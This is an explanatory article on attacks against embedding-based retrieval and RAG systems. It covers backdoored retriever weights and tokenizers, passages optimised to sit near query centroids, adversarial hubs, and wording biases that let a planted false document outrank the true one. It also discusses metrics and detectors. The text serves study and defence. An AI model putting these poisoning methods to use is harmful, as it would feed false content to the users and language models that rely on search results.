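# How retrieval can be manipulated through embedding models: backdoors, crafted passages and detection

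## How embedding-based retrieval works and where it can be tampered with

An embedding model is a neural network that maps a text to a vector, a list of numbers, so that related texts get vectors that are close together. Search systems use embedding models to find documents by meaning, whereas older systems matched words. A model used this way is called a retriever, and the collection of passages it searches is called the corpus. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, illustrate the advantage with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage that answers it describes an actor known for playing the villain Sauron. A keyword system has trouble matching the two because the passage never uses the words "bad guy", but an embedding model can place them near each other.

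Google's AI Overviews, the code editor Cursor and the chat interface OpenWebUI all use embedding-based retrieval, according to *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024). Anyone who can influence which passages rank highest can therefore influence what a reader or language model sees. An attacker can tamper with the embedding model or write passages that exploit an unmodified one. Even without an attacker, a model can favour some texts over others.

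### From text to ranking

Before anyone asks a question, the system's operator cuts the documents into passages. Karpukhin and colleagues, for example, cut English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. A passage encoder then turns each passage into a vector, in their case one of 768 numbers, and the operator stores the vectors in an index, a data structure built for fast nearest-neighbour search. When a question arrives, a query encoder turns it into a vector of the same length, and the system returns the k passages whose vectors score highest against it. Karpukhin and colleagues typically set k between 20 and 100, but it is often smaller when a language model has to read the results.

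The score is usually the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the product of the vectors' lengths, so only their directions count. The two measures are equal when both vectors have length one. Otherwise they can differ, because lengthening a passage vector raises its inner product with every query vector that points in roughly the same direction.

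A two-dimensional example shows how a small change to one vector can reverse a ranking. Let the query vector be (0.80, 0.60), passage A (0.60, 0.80) and passage B (0.96, 0.28), all of length one. A scores 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.960 and B scores 0.936, so A ranks first. Turning the query vector three degrees towards B, to about (0.83, 0.56), reverses the order. Turning B's vector five degrees towards the original query instead, to about (0.93, 0.36), also reverses it.

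| Situation | Score of A | Score of B | First result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.960 | 0.936 | A |
| Query vector turned by 3° | 0.944 | 0.953 | B |
| Vector of B turned by 5° | 0.960 | 0.963 | B |

Someone who controls the model can produce the kind of change shown in the second row. They can also produce the change in the third row, but so can someone who only rewrites passage B.

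The retriever scores each passage independently of the others. Because of this, an attacker who has the model can calculate how well a new passage will score against a given query without seeing the rest of the corpus. Whether the passage reaches the top k still depends on the other passages' scores. More expressive models read the question and passage together, but the operator could not then compute passage vectors in advance, and search over millions of passages is fast only because those vectors are precomputed.

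### How training places the vectors

Nothing in the architecture of the network makes "bad guy" and "villain" neighbours. Training does that, and the dominant method is contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching query-passage pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, give the usual loss function. For a query $q$, its matching passage $p^+$ and a candidate set $S$ that contains $p^+$ along with a number of non-matching passages (the negatives), the loss is

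$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{p \in S} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,p)/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right passage when choosing among the passages in $S$. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and grows as other passages score nearly as well or better. Training adjusts the encoders' weights to reduce the average loss over many queries.

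The symbol $\tau$ is the temperature, a constant that sets how much small differences in score matter. In the toy case, A scores 0.024 higher than B. If A is the right passage and B the only negative, A gets a probability of 51% at a temperature of 1 and 92% at a temperature of 0.01. *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025) uses 0.01 and describes that value as common practice, so gaps as small as those in the table already matter in ordinary training.

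Datasets supply the matching passages, but negatives must come from elsewhere. Taking them from the training batch requires the least computation. If a batch holds 128 questions, each with its own matching passage, the other 127 passages can serve as in-batch negatives for any one question, and a single matrix multiplication yields all the scores. Most are easy to reject, since a passage about tax law looks nothing like one about Sauron. Hard negatives are wrong passages that look right. Karpukhin and colleagues added one per question by using BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, to pick a top-ranked passage that shared many words with the question but did not contain the answer. A later method, ANCE, uses the half-trained retriever itself to find wrong passages that it currently ranks highly.

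Hard negatives improve retrieval. On MS MARCO, a widely used search benchmark, Wischounig and colleagues report a mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the first relevant result, counted within the top ten) of 0.261 with in-batch negatives, 0.299 with BM25 negatives added and 0.330 with ANCE. But the survey cites an estimate that 70% of top-ranked passages without a relevance label are in fact relevant, so choosing hard negatives carelessly penalizes the model for ranking relevant passages highly. Developers therefore filter out negatives that are likely to be relevant. *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* drops any hard negative that a slower, more accurate model scores at more than 60% of the matching passage's score.

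These choices affect how a retriever can be manipulated, because the training pairs determine which texts it places close together. Some effects arise without an attacker. Wischounig and colleagues note, for example, that BM25 negatives can bias a model towards surface wording. But the loss doesn't account for why two texts match. If an attacker plants pairs that share an irrelevant pattern, the model can learn to place any query with that pattern near any passage with it, just as it learns to place "bad guy" near "villain". *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this property and reports that hard negatives made the retrievers it tested more susceptible.

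### Who reads the results

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the retriever selects the top k passages for a question, as in plain search. The system then places them in a language model's input with the question, instead of showing them to a person, and the model writes an answer. RAG is meant to ground the answer in text that the operator can update and check.

Search agents repeat the cycle in rounds, as Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) describe in *Backdoor in the Loop*. In each round, the agent, a language model, reasons about what it still lacks and writes a query. The retriever returns passages, the system adds them to the history, and the agent either searches again or answers. The passages from one round therefore affect the next query and the decision to stop, as well as the answer. An attacker's passage that ranked first in one round may drop out in the next because the agent has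 rephrased the query. But in the system that Xu and colleagues studied, the retriever receives the user's original question joined to the agent's new query in every round, so a trigger in the original question keeps reaching the retriever however the agent rewords the rest.

### What an attacker may control

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by what the attacker controls, such as the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the data that a deployed model processes. In retrieval, the attacker may also control text in the corpus. Altering that text takes effect when someone searches and, unlike altering training data, doesn't change the model.

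Attackers differ in what they know and what they can change. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's study, the attacker can read the model's weights but not change them, and can add passages to the corpus but not read the rest of it. Long and colleagues assume an attacker who never sees the weights but tampers with part of the training data and adds passages to the corpus. Xu and colleagues' attacker supplies the weights and may know the corpus, for instance because it is public, but cannot change it. An attacker can also tamper with the software around the weights. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) replaces the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a model processes, with one that mistranslates chosen words and leaves all others alone. That work concerned language models in general, but text embedding models also depend on tokenizers.

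| The attacker controls | What this allows | What it does not give | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus text | Adding passages whose vectors lie close to chosen queries and which carry the attacker's message | Any hold on query vectors or on the vectors of other passages | Ben-Tov and Sharif |
| Training data | Teaching the model to link a pattern in queries to a pattern in passages, while the victim runs the training | Control over training settings; new content still requires access to the corpus | Long and colleagues |
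| Model weights | Moving query and passage vectors, always or only on a trigger; promoting or burying documents already in the corpus | New text in the corpus | Xu and colleagues |
| Model code, including the tokenizer | Changing the input before it reaches the weights, or the scores afterwards | Any effect unless the victim runs the supplied files | *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks* |

Which row is most worrying depends on the deployment, and each research group argues for its own. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that many systems index Wikipedia, Reddit comments or customer records, where outsiders can write. They assume the attacker knows the retriever's weights, which is plausible because, by their count, seven of the ten best-performing retrievers were open source, and one small public model had passed 300 million downloads by February 2025. Xu and colleagues counter that outsiders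 can't easily add to a curated collection of scientific papers or official documentation, but its operator may well download a retriever from a public repository because training one is expensive. Both descriptions fit real systems. An operator with a closed corpus and a downloaded model faces mainly the threats in the third and fourth rows. One with an open corpus and a model trained in-house faces mainly those in the first row, plus those in the second if outsiders contributed training data.

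Control of the weights is the most far-reaching of these because the same supplier usually provides both encoders. Karpukhin and colleagues trained two networks, one for questions and one for passages. *Multi-Field Adaptive Retrieval* (2024) describes other systems that use a single encoder for both. In either design, one release typically contains everything the operator needs, and the operator uses it to embed a clean corpus. Whoever altered the model can therefore move both the question vectors and the passage vectors, which covers both kinds of turn in the toy example.

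Tampering is easier to hide on the query side than on the passage side, though. The operator computes the passage vectors once, before any query arrives, so a shifted passage vector affects every user and may show up in ordinary quality tests. The model computes each query vector when the query arrives, so a tampered model can leave that vector unchanged unless a trigger is present.

### Backdoors, crafted passages and ordinary bias

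A backdoor is behaviour that someone has hidden in a model and that stays inactive until a particular input, the trigger, appears. The trigger can be a single word, but Xu and colleagues also list earlier attacks on retrievers in which it is a grammatical error, a whole topic or one specific question. A crafted passage is a text that an attacker has optimised until its vector lies close to the vectors of chosen queries, without changing the model. An ordinary bias is a preference that nobody planted, such as the leaning towards surface wording that training with BM25 negatives can cause.

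In principle, crafted passages, backdoored models and ordinary bias can be told apart by removing or replacing components. Deleting a crafted passage ends its effect. A backdoor stops working once the model is replaced with a clean one and the corpus is re-embedded. Ordinary bias persists when any single passage is deleted, and it should reappear in other models with similar training. The test is not conclusive, because a crafted passage may also stop working after a change of model if its author fitted it closely to the old one.

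The categories also overlap in practice. The attack of Long and colleagues needs both a backdoor in the model and matching passages in the corpus. Attackers who craft passages can exploit regularities that clean models already have, such as hubs (items that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries) and anisotropy (the crowding of vectors into a narrow range of directions). A backdoor triggered by a topic may look like a bias on that topic, so you cannot tell from search results alone whether the behaviour was intended.

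The phrase "embedding-layer backdoor" can also mean an attack on a language model's embedding layer, the table where the model looks up a vector for each token of its input. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, replaced the row for one rare word in the embedding layers of text classifiers. The classifiers then gave the attacker's label to sentences with that word. Their output for all other sentences stayed exactly the same because no other parameter had changed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also use the term in this sense. Their main example, EmbedX, ties many words, spelling variants and translations to one trigger vector.

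An embedding model used for retrieval is a whole network, and the token table is only its first layer. *Apple of Sodom* (2022) swapped the token tables of a backdoored sentence-embedding model and a clean one to find out which layers contained the backdoor. The experiment compared the vectors that the two resulting models produced for 200 sentences and for copies of those sentences with the trigger added. The backdoor was in the later layers, so replacing the token table with a clean one would not remove it.

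### How researchers measure an attack

Retrieval hit rate, which Ben-Tov and Sharif call appeared@k, is the share of targeted queries for which the attacker's passage appears in the top k results. The figure means little without k, and for search agents it also depends on how hits are counted across search rounds. Xu and colleagues report separately how often the target document reaches the top three in at least one round and how often it does so in every round.

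*PoisonedRAG* (2024) defines attack success rate as the share of targeted queries for which the final answer is the one the attacker wanted. Other papers use the term more loosely, so two that both report 90% may have measured quite different things. For classifiers, Li and colleagues count how many correctly classified inputs flip to the attacker's label once the trigger is present. For attempts to break a model's safety training, they use one minus the refusal rate. Long and colleagues apply the term to retrieval itself.

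A backdoored retriever can return an attacker's passage without changing the answer a language model gives. In an example from Long and colleagues, a user asks how tall the actor who plays Hagrid is, makes some grammatical mistakes, and the retriever returns an advertisement for a fringed skirt. On a page of search results, the advertiser gets what it wants because the user sees the advertisement. But suppose a language model reads the top five passages, which include both the advertisement and an article that gives the actor's height. Since the advertisement contains no height, the model will most likely take the figure from the article and answer correctly. The query would then count as a retrieval hit but not as an attack success.

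*PoisonedRAG* says that an effective attack on RAG must get its passage into the top k and then make the language model produce the wanted answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) calls these two conditions retrievability and generation effectiveness. According to *Architecture Matters* (2026), the attack meets them by joining two pieces of text, one optimised to match the query and one that states the false answer as fact. It also inserts five such passages per question into a system that retrieves five, so the language model may see nothing else. A single planted passage has to compete with any genuine evidence retrieved alongside it.

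Even without an attacker, good retrieval does not guarantee a good answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the retriever built by Karpukhin and colleagues returned the answer in its top 20 passages for 78.4% of questions, but the full system answered 41.5% correctly. An attack can cause a wrong answer even if no attacker-written passage is retrieved. One attack that Xu and colleagues describe pushes supporting documents out of the results and leaves the agent with irrelevant ones. Measuring how often a planted passage is retrieved would not reveal this attack.

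Clean performance is retrieval quality on queries that the attacker does not target. It matters because an operator who notices a drop in quality will look for the cause. A common measure is nDCG@k, normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first k results. It divides each result's relevance score by $\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$, adds up the results, and divides the total by the total for a perfect ordering. With one relevant passage, the value is 1 at rank one, 0.63 at rank two and 0.5 at rank three. In the toy example, if A is the relevant passage, the three-degree turn lowers nDCG from 1 to 0.63. An attacker with a backdoor wants that loss only on triggered queries. Li and colleagues also count how often the attack behaviour appears without the trigger, which reveals a backdoor that activates too easily.

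Researchers often measure answer quality with exact match and F1. Exact match is 1 if the answer is the same as the reference word for word, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of words in the answer that belong to the reference) and recall (the share of reference words that the answer contains). If the reference is "Robbie Coltrane" and the system replies "actor Robbie Coltrane", exact match is 0, but precision is two thirds and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8. A fall in F1 shows that answers got worse, but not whether the system gave the answers the attacker wanted.

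AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector separates manipulated items from clean ones. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. Guessing yields 50% and perfect separation 100%. A value far below 50% is also informative, because reversing the detector's scores turns 10% into 90%. Xu and colleagues therefore report the average distance from 50% in either direction.

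A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms if manipulated items are rare. For example, if one model in a set of a thousand is compromised, a detector that catches 90% of compromised models and flags 5% of clean ones will flag about 51 models, at most one of which is compromised.

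## What the geometry of embedding spaces predicts

To rank first for one known question, a crafted passage needs a vector close to that question's vector. Shaping what people read about a public figure or a product is harder, because the passage must score well against many query vectors at once, including those of questions whose wording the attacker can't predict. Geometry limits how well a single passage can do this, and the limit depends mainly on how similar the queries are to one another.

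### The best position for one passage

A passage enters the top k for a query if it outscores the passage that currently holds rank k. Ben-Tov and Sharif start from the aim of passing that threshold for as many targeted queries as possible. An attacker without access to the corpus doesn't know the thresholds, though, and a count that moves in whole steps gives no hint of which small change to the text would help. They therefore maximise the average similarity to a sample of $n$ queries instead. For query vectors $q_1, \dots, q_n$ and a passage vector $p$, that average is

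$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \cdot p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)\cdot p = c \cdot p$$

where $c$ is the centroid, the mean of the query vectors. The attacker now has one target vector, however many queries the sample contains. If $p$ has length one, the product is largest when $p$ points in the same direction as $c$, and its value there is the length of $c$.

That length follows from the similarities among the queries. Suppose the query vectors also have length one and the average cosine between two different queries is $r$. Squaring the centroid gives $n$ products of a query with itself, each equal to 1, and $n(n-1)$ products of different queries, which average $r$:

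$$\|c\|^2 = \frac{n + n(n-1)r}{n^2} = \frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

The square root is the highest average cosine that any single passage can reach. For 100 queries, this maximum is 0.10 if the queries are unrelated ($r = 0$), 0.46 at $r = 0.2$ and 0.78 at $r = 0.6$. Adding more queries of the same kind hardly lowers it, because it approaches $\sqrt{r}$ as $n$ grows.

The same algebra applies to queries the attacker has not seen. If a new query has an average cosine of $r$ with the sample queries, its expected cosine with the ideal passage is $r$ divided by the length of the centroid. With 100 sample queries, this is 0.44 at $r = 0.2$ and 0.77 at $r = 0.6$. With only ten, it is 0.38 and 0.75, so a small sample works almost as well as a large one when the queries resemble each other. Queries on one topic should therefore be much easier to capture than an unrelated mixture, and Ben-Tov and Sharif's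 attacks did need far fewer passages for a single concept than for general queries.

Average similarity is only a proxy for the number of queries captured. If two queries are at right angles and each has a threshold of 0.8, the vector halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with both and captures neither. A vector identical to the first query captures that query, although its average is only 0.5. Ben-Tov and Sharif write that fully maximising the average guarantees a place in the top k. This is true for one query under cosine scoring, where the best vector is the query's own and nothing can outscore it, but the example shows that it fails in general. The proxy still worked well in their experiments, where average similarity and the retrieval hit rate on unseen queries rose together as they optimised passages for particular concepts.

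The formula also describes vectors, but an attacker has to supply text. Some vectors may have no text that maps to them, or none that anyone can find.

### Crowding raises genuine scores too

$r$ can be high because the queries share a topic, or because the whole space is anisotropic, so that even unrelated texts have a high cosine. If embeddings were spread evenly over all directions, the cosine of two random texts would usually be within a few multiples of $1/\sqrt{d}$ of zero, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For the common size of 768, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 0.04.

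Crowding helps the attacker less than a comparison of 0.78 with 0.46 suggests, because it also raises the scores of the genuine passages that the attacker must outscore. A simple model shows how much of the gain remains. Let every query and every genuine passage consist of a part common to all of them and an individual part. If the common part makes up a share $r$ of the squared length, a query and a passage whose individual parts have cosine $s$ have an overall cosine of $r + (1-r)s$.

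| Passage | Cosine with query at r = 0.2 | Cosine with query at r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal crafted passage for 100 queries (average) | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Genuine passage, individual parts at s = 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Genuine passage, individual parts at s = 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Crowding lifts the crafted passage above the moderately relevant passage, but the highly relevant one stays ahead. For a large number of queries, the crafted passage wins whenever $s$ is below $\sqrt{r}/(1+\sqrt{r})$. That limit is 0.31 at $r = 0.2$ and 0.44 at $r = 0.6$, and it never exceeds 0.5. In this model, crowding favours the attacker, but by less than the raw cosines suggest. The attacker has this advantage because a crafted passage can lie at the centre, whereas genuine passages each have their own subject and so lie around it. The model also implies that a query with several very good answers in the corpus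 is harder to capture than one with none.

### Why long vectors matter

The discussion so far assumed vectors of length one. Under inner-product scoring, an attacker can also raise a passage's score by making its vector longer. In the earlier toy example, passage A scored 0.960 against the query (0.80, 0.60), and a unit vector in the query's direction would score 1. A passage with the vector (0, 2) has a cosine of only 0.6 with the query, but its length of 2 raises its inner product to 1.2. It therefore ranks first under inner-product scoring, but last under cosine scoring.

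Under inner-product scoring, a crafted passage with a long enough embedding can outrank genuine passages for any query with which it has a positive cosine. Suppose genuine passages have length one and a cosine of at most 0.9 with any query. A crafted passage with a cosine of at least 0.2 to every query then outranks them all once its length exceeds 4.5. Extra length does not help when the angle to the query is 90 degrees or more, because the score stays at zero or becomes more negative. But in an anisotropic space few queries are at such a wide angle to the centroid, so crowding and inner-product scoring reinforce each other.

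Ben-Tov and Sharif give an example from Contriever-MS, a retriever that scores passages by inner product. For the query "Hopalong Cassidy's horse's name", the query's own text scores 2.36, the best genuine passage 1.97 and the crafted passage 4.29. Under cosine similarity, no passage could outscore the query's own text, which would score the maximum of 1. The query vector's length is the square root of 2.36, about 1.54, so the crafted passage's vector must have a length of at least about 2.8 to score 4.29. Vectors for ordinary passages in this model are rarely longer than 2.

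An attacker can't set a vector's length directly, because the model computes the vector from the text. Some models also allow little variation in length. ANCE, another inner-product retriever, ends with layer normalisation, which rescales the entries of each vector to a standard spread. Its average score was 698 for unrelated text and 719 for crafted passages, a difference of 3%, so it probably behaves much like a cosine model. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why some inner-product models produce long vectors so much more readily than others.

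### Hubs that nobody planted

Hubs can form without any attacker. Researchers in music retrieval, speech recognition and fingerprint identification had each encountered them before Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) offered a general explanation in *Hubs in Space*. *Hubs in Space* extends a shorter 2009 paper, *Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data*.

Researchers can count how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points. The average count is always k, since every point has k nearest neighbours, but the counts can be spread evenly or very unevenly. Their skewness is zero when the distribution is symmetric and positive when a few points have counts far above the rest. For 10,000 random points from a normal distribution, with k = 5 and straight-line distance, skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.06 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

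The hubs were the points near the mean of the data. In 100 dimensions, the rank correlation between a point's count and its distance from the mean was −0.87, where −1 means the two orders are exact opposites. In 3 dimensions it was −0.05. In 100 dimensions, nearly all points lie about 10 units from the mean, with a standard deviation of 0.7. A typical point is about 14.1 units from another random point, while a point two standard deviations nearer the mean is about 13.1 units from one. That 1-unit gap is larger than the standard deviation of a typical point's distances to the others, which is about 0.9, so the more central point gets onto many more neighbour lists. Radovanović and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data with enough dimensions, this gap in average distance keeps widening as more dimensions are added.

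However, the normally distributed data produced no hubs when cosine replaced straight-line distance, which matters for retrieval. Those points are spread evenly around zero, so they have no mean direction. Points with coordinates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 did produce hubs under cosine. Their coordinates are all positive, so they point in broadly similar directions, and the average cosine between two of them is about 0.75 in high dimensions. High dimension alone is therefore not enough to create hubs under cosine scoring. The points also need a mean direction, which an anisotropic space provides.

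Radovanović and colleagues also examined 50 real data sets. Skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions and 0.80 with an estimate of intrinsic dimensionality, the number of directions in which the data vary. Shuffling the values within each column, which destroys the dependencies between columns and raises the intrinsic dimensionality, increased skewness in the vast majority of the high-dimensional sets. Real data form clusters, and the hubs in these sets tended to lie near cluster centres more than near the overall mean. The text collections among the 50 used word counts, not neural embeddings, so their figures do not apply directly to modern retrievers.

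Critics have since attributed hubs to a density gradient, meaning that the data thin out from a centre towards an edge, rather than to high dimension itself. They report high-dimensional data without hubs and low-dimensional data with them. Older theory cited by Radovanović and colleagues supports part of this objection, because on a torus, a space that wraps around and so has no centre or edge, the counts stay close to even in any number of dimensions. The two accounts are compatible if the gradient supplies the centre and high dimension strengthens its effect. The cause matters little to an attacker, because a central position is valuable under either account.

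Unlike in these experiments, queries and passages in retrieval are separate sets, and a passage's rank depends on its closeness to the queries. Genuine passages seldom land on the query centroid, but an attacker can craft one that does. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, apply the same centroid reasoning to images and audio. In their test with 25,000 captions as queries, the most common natural hub ranked first for 102 captions, while a crafted image ranked first for more than 21,000. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, build a scanner based on that contrast.

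### Spending a budget of several passages

When the targeted queries are too varied for one passage, an attacker can add more passages, each aimed at some of the queries. Suppose 100 queries fall into five topics of 20, with an average cosine of 0.6 within a topic and 0.1 between topics. The average pairwise cosine $r$ over all 100 is 0.196, so a single passage can have an average cosine of at most 0.45 with the queries. Five passages, one per topic, can each average 0.79 over their own 20 queries. If every threshold were 0.7, a passage at the overall centroid would capture no queries, while the five would capture most or all of them.

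Real queries do not come in neat groups, and the best division is hard to find. Each possible passage captures the queries whose thresholds it beats. Choosing B passages to capture as many queries as possible is therefore a version of the set-cover problem, which asks whether B sets from a given list can cover every element of a larger set. Set cover is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

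Ben-Tov and Sharif claim the same hardness for their problem, but their proof has a gap. It turns a set with $m$ members into a vector with $m$ ones and requires an inner product of 1 with each member's query. Such a vector has length $\sqrt{m}$, but their definition of the problem allows only length 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 lowers the inner products to $1/\sqrt{m}$, below the required value. Dropping the length limit doesn't fix the proof, because a single all-ones vector would then capture every query. The claim does hold for an attacker who must choose from a finite list of candidate passages, because one can write any set-cover problem in that form.

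The proposed practical solution is k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into groups so that they lie as close as possible to their group's centroid. For a group of $m$ unit vectors with centroid $c$, the total squared distance from the centroid is $m(1-\|c\|^2)$. Making the groups tighter therefore makes their centroids longer, which raises the best average that each passage can reach. In simulations, k-means beat most alternatives. For some models and budgets below 100 passages, a greedy method that repeatedly picks the candidate capturing the most remaining queries did slightly better, by about half a percentage point in one case. But the greedy method needs the thresholds, which require access to the corpus.

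### How nine models compare with the predictions

If the geometric explanation is right, retrievers that score by inner product should be easier to attack than those that use cosine, and among the cosine models, the more anisotropic ones should be easier to attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif report both patterns across nine open retrievers. The table orders the models by how often one crafted passage reached the top ten for unseen queries about a concept, averaged over eight concepts. The third column shows the average cosine between a query and an unrelated statement, a rough substitute for anisotropy, which Ben-Tov and Sharif measure on random pairs of texts. The last column gives the results of a simulation without text, in which they placed 100 vectors exactly at the centres of groups of general queries. For the inner-product models, they also gave these vectors a length near the top of the normal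 range.

| Model | Scoring | Cosine of unrelated text | One crafted passage, one concept | 100 ideal vectors, general queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Inner product | – | 99.9% | 96.1% |
| Contriever-MS | Inner product | – | 99.2% | 62.0% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 0.166 | 51.4% | 81.1% |
| E5 | Cosine | 0.685 | 42.6% | 47.1% |
| ANCE | Inner product | – | 29.2% | 39.0% |
| mMPNet | Inner product | – | 24.7% | 18.5% |
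| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 0.397 | 17.0% | 11.5% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 0.016 | 12.4% | 1.3% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 0.001 | 5.0% | 1.1% |

With a single passage, success averages 63% across the four inner-product models and 26% across the five cosine models. The two Contriever models account for almost all of that difference, since the inner-product average falls to 27% without them. Randomly shuffling the scoring labels among the nine models would give the inner-product group at least as large an advantage in 12 of the 126 possible arrangements, or about 10% of the time. There is better evidence from within a single model, Contriever-MS. When Ben-Tov and Sharif penalised long vectors while crafting passages for it, success fell sharply once lengths dropped below about 2, so length does matter for that model.

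The evidence on anisotropy is similarly mixed. MiniLM and aMPNet, where unrelated texts have a cosine near zero, are the two hardest models to attack, as predicted. But Arctic is the easiest cosine model to attack even though its cosine for unrelated texts is only 0.166, and GTR-T5 is much harder to attack at 0.397. The rank correlation between this cosine and attack success is 0.7 over the five cosine models, and random orderings would reach that about 12% of the time. Ben-Tov and Sharif later attacked three newer cosine models, Stella, Qwen3-Embedding and GTE-ModernBERT, with ten passages per concept. Adding these lowers the correlation to about 0.5, mainly because Stella has a cosine of 0.196 for unrelated texts but the lowest success rate of the eight. Stella is also much larger than the others, and Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that they had not tuned the attack for models of its size.

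Among the cosine models, the simulation's results range from 1% to 81%. The simulation uses no text, so this range cannot come from differences in how hard it is to find suitable text. Something in the arrangement of queries and genuine passages must make the centre of a query group far more valuable to an attacker in Arctic than in aMPNet. Possible explanations include anisotropy and how closely genuine passages match their queries, which sets the thresholds.

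Nine models is a small sample for separating such explanations, and these nine are not independent. Arctic's developers trained it on top of E5, the two Contriever models share an origin, and so do the two MPNet models, so the nine form about six families. Even a correlation of 0.8 over nine independent models would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.96, and with six models the interval would include zero. Ben-Tov and Sharif also looked for explanations after noticing the differences between models, so the support for their hypotheses comes from the same data that prompted them. They leave the question of cause to later work.

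The comparison supports the paper's advice to test attacks on varied models, since much earlier work relied on Contriever, which is exceptionally easy to attack. It cannot show how vulnerable a particular retriever is, or confirm the paper's suggestion that training for a more even spread of directions would deter attacks. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the MPNet pair, where the inner-product version was about five times as easy to capture with one passage (24.7% against 5.0%), but the two models also differ in their fine-tuning and in how they combine token vectors. A proper test would train one base model several times on the same data, changing only the scoring rule or the spread of directions, and attack each version in the same way.

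## Measurements of bias in ordinary embedding models

A passage's wording affects its score in ways unrelated to whether it answers the query. Researchers can measure this bias in an unmodified model by writing two versions of a passage that differ in one property, such as length, and comparing their scores for the same query. An attacker who knows of a consistent bias can exploit it with ordinary writing, without the model weights or the optimisation that crafted passages usually need.

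### Short, early, repeated and literal

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) built its test passages from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators marked facts as triples, such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). A template turns the first two parts into a question, "Where was Albert Einstein educated?", and the third part is the answer. The annotations show which sentences name the subject and which contain the answer, so the researchers could assemble passages sentence by sentence. They compared 250 pairs of passages for each property on six retrievers, including Contriever and Dragon+.

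| Property | Higher-scoring version | Lower-scoring version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The answer sentence alone | The same sentence followed by the rest of the article |
| Position | Answer sentence first | Answer sentence later |
| Repetition | Two extra sentences that name the subject | Two extra sentences that do not |
| Literal match | Same form of the name as in the query | Another form, such as "United States" for "US" |

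Both versions in each pair contain the answer, so a retriever that scored passages only on whether they contain the answer would score them about equally. Fayyaz and colleagues report paired t-statistics, which grow with both the effect size and the number of pairs. Dividing by the square root of the number of pairs, 250, gives the average score difference in standard deviations of the differences. For short names, the literal-match effect is 0.9 for Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO and 1.05 for Dragon+. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the version with the literal match scores higher in over 80% of pairs.

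A further test replaced the answer sentence with another sentence about the same subject. The two Dragon models gave clearly higher scores to the passage with the answer, but the original Contriever, which was not trained on relevance labels, gave it lower scores on average. In many cases, the answer's presence affected the score less than length, position or the form of a name did.

### When the biases combine

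Fayyaz and colleagues then tested whether these biases could outweigh the presence of the answer, using pairs of documents. One document, the foil, repeats the subject's name twice and adds a sentence about the subject that doesn't contain the answer. The other has the answer sentence in the middle, with the same four unrelated sentences before and after it. For a question about who published the game Assassin's Creed Unity, the foil mentions only the game's mixed reviews, while the other document names the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of a text about a Nigerian town.

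The six retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher between 0.4% and 2.4% of the time. ColBERT, which makes a finer-grained comparison by storing a vector for every token instead of one per passage, reached 7.6%. ReasonIR-8B, a much larger embedding model built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, reached 8.0%, so both models still failed more than 90% of the time.

Dilution probably explains much of this result. Suppose that a passage's vector is the average of its sentences' vectors, and that the unrelated sentences are at right angles to the query, the answer sentence and each other. Padding the answer sentence as in this test then lowers its cosine with the query from, say, 0.80 to 0.19, and almost any passage that stays on the subject will score higher. Real pages seldom surround an answer with so much unrelated text. Before the experiments, Fayyaz and colleagues had examined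 60 retrieval errors, and their tally better shows which biases matter in practice. A long document played a part in 55% of the errors, a literal mismatch in 18%, repetition in 10% and position in 3%.

They also used the biases to promote false information by adding to the foil a sentence with a wrong answer (in the example, that Electronic Arts published the game). Five of the six retrievers scored this false document above the true one in all 250 pairs, and Contriever did so in 98.8%. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of questions correctly when given the document with the evidence. With the false document, the language models were less accurate than with no document at all, a drop that the paper puts at 34%. The test gave the language model one document at a time, so it does not show how the false document would fare in a top-k list against well-written pages on the same subject. The paper does not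 test retraining or reranking as a remedy.

### Position in long documents

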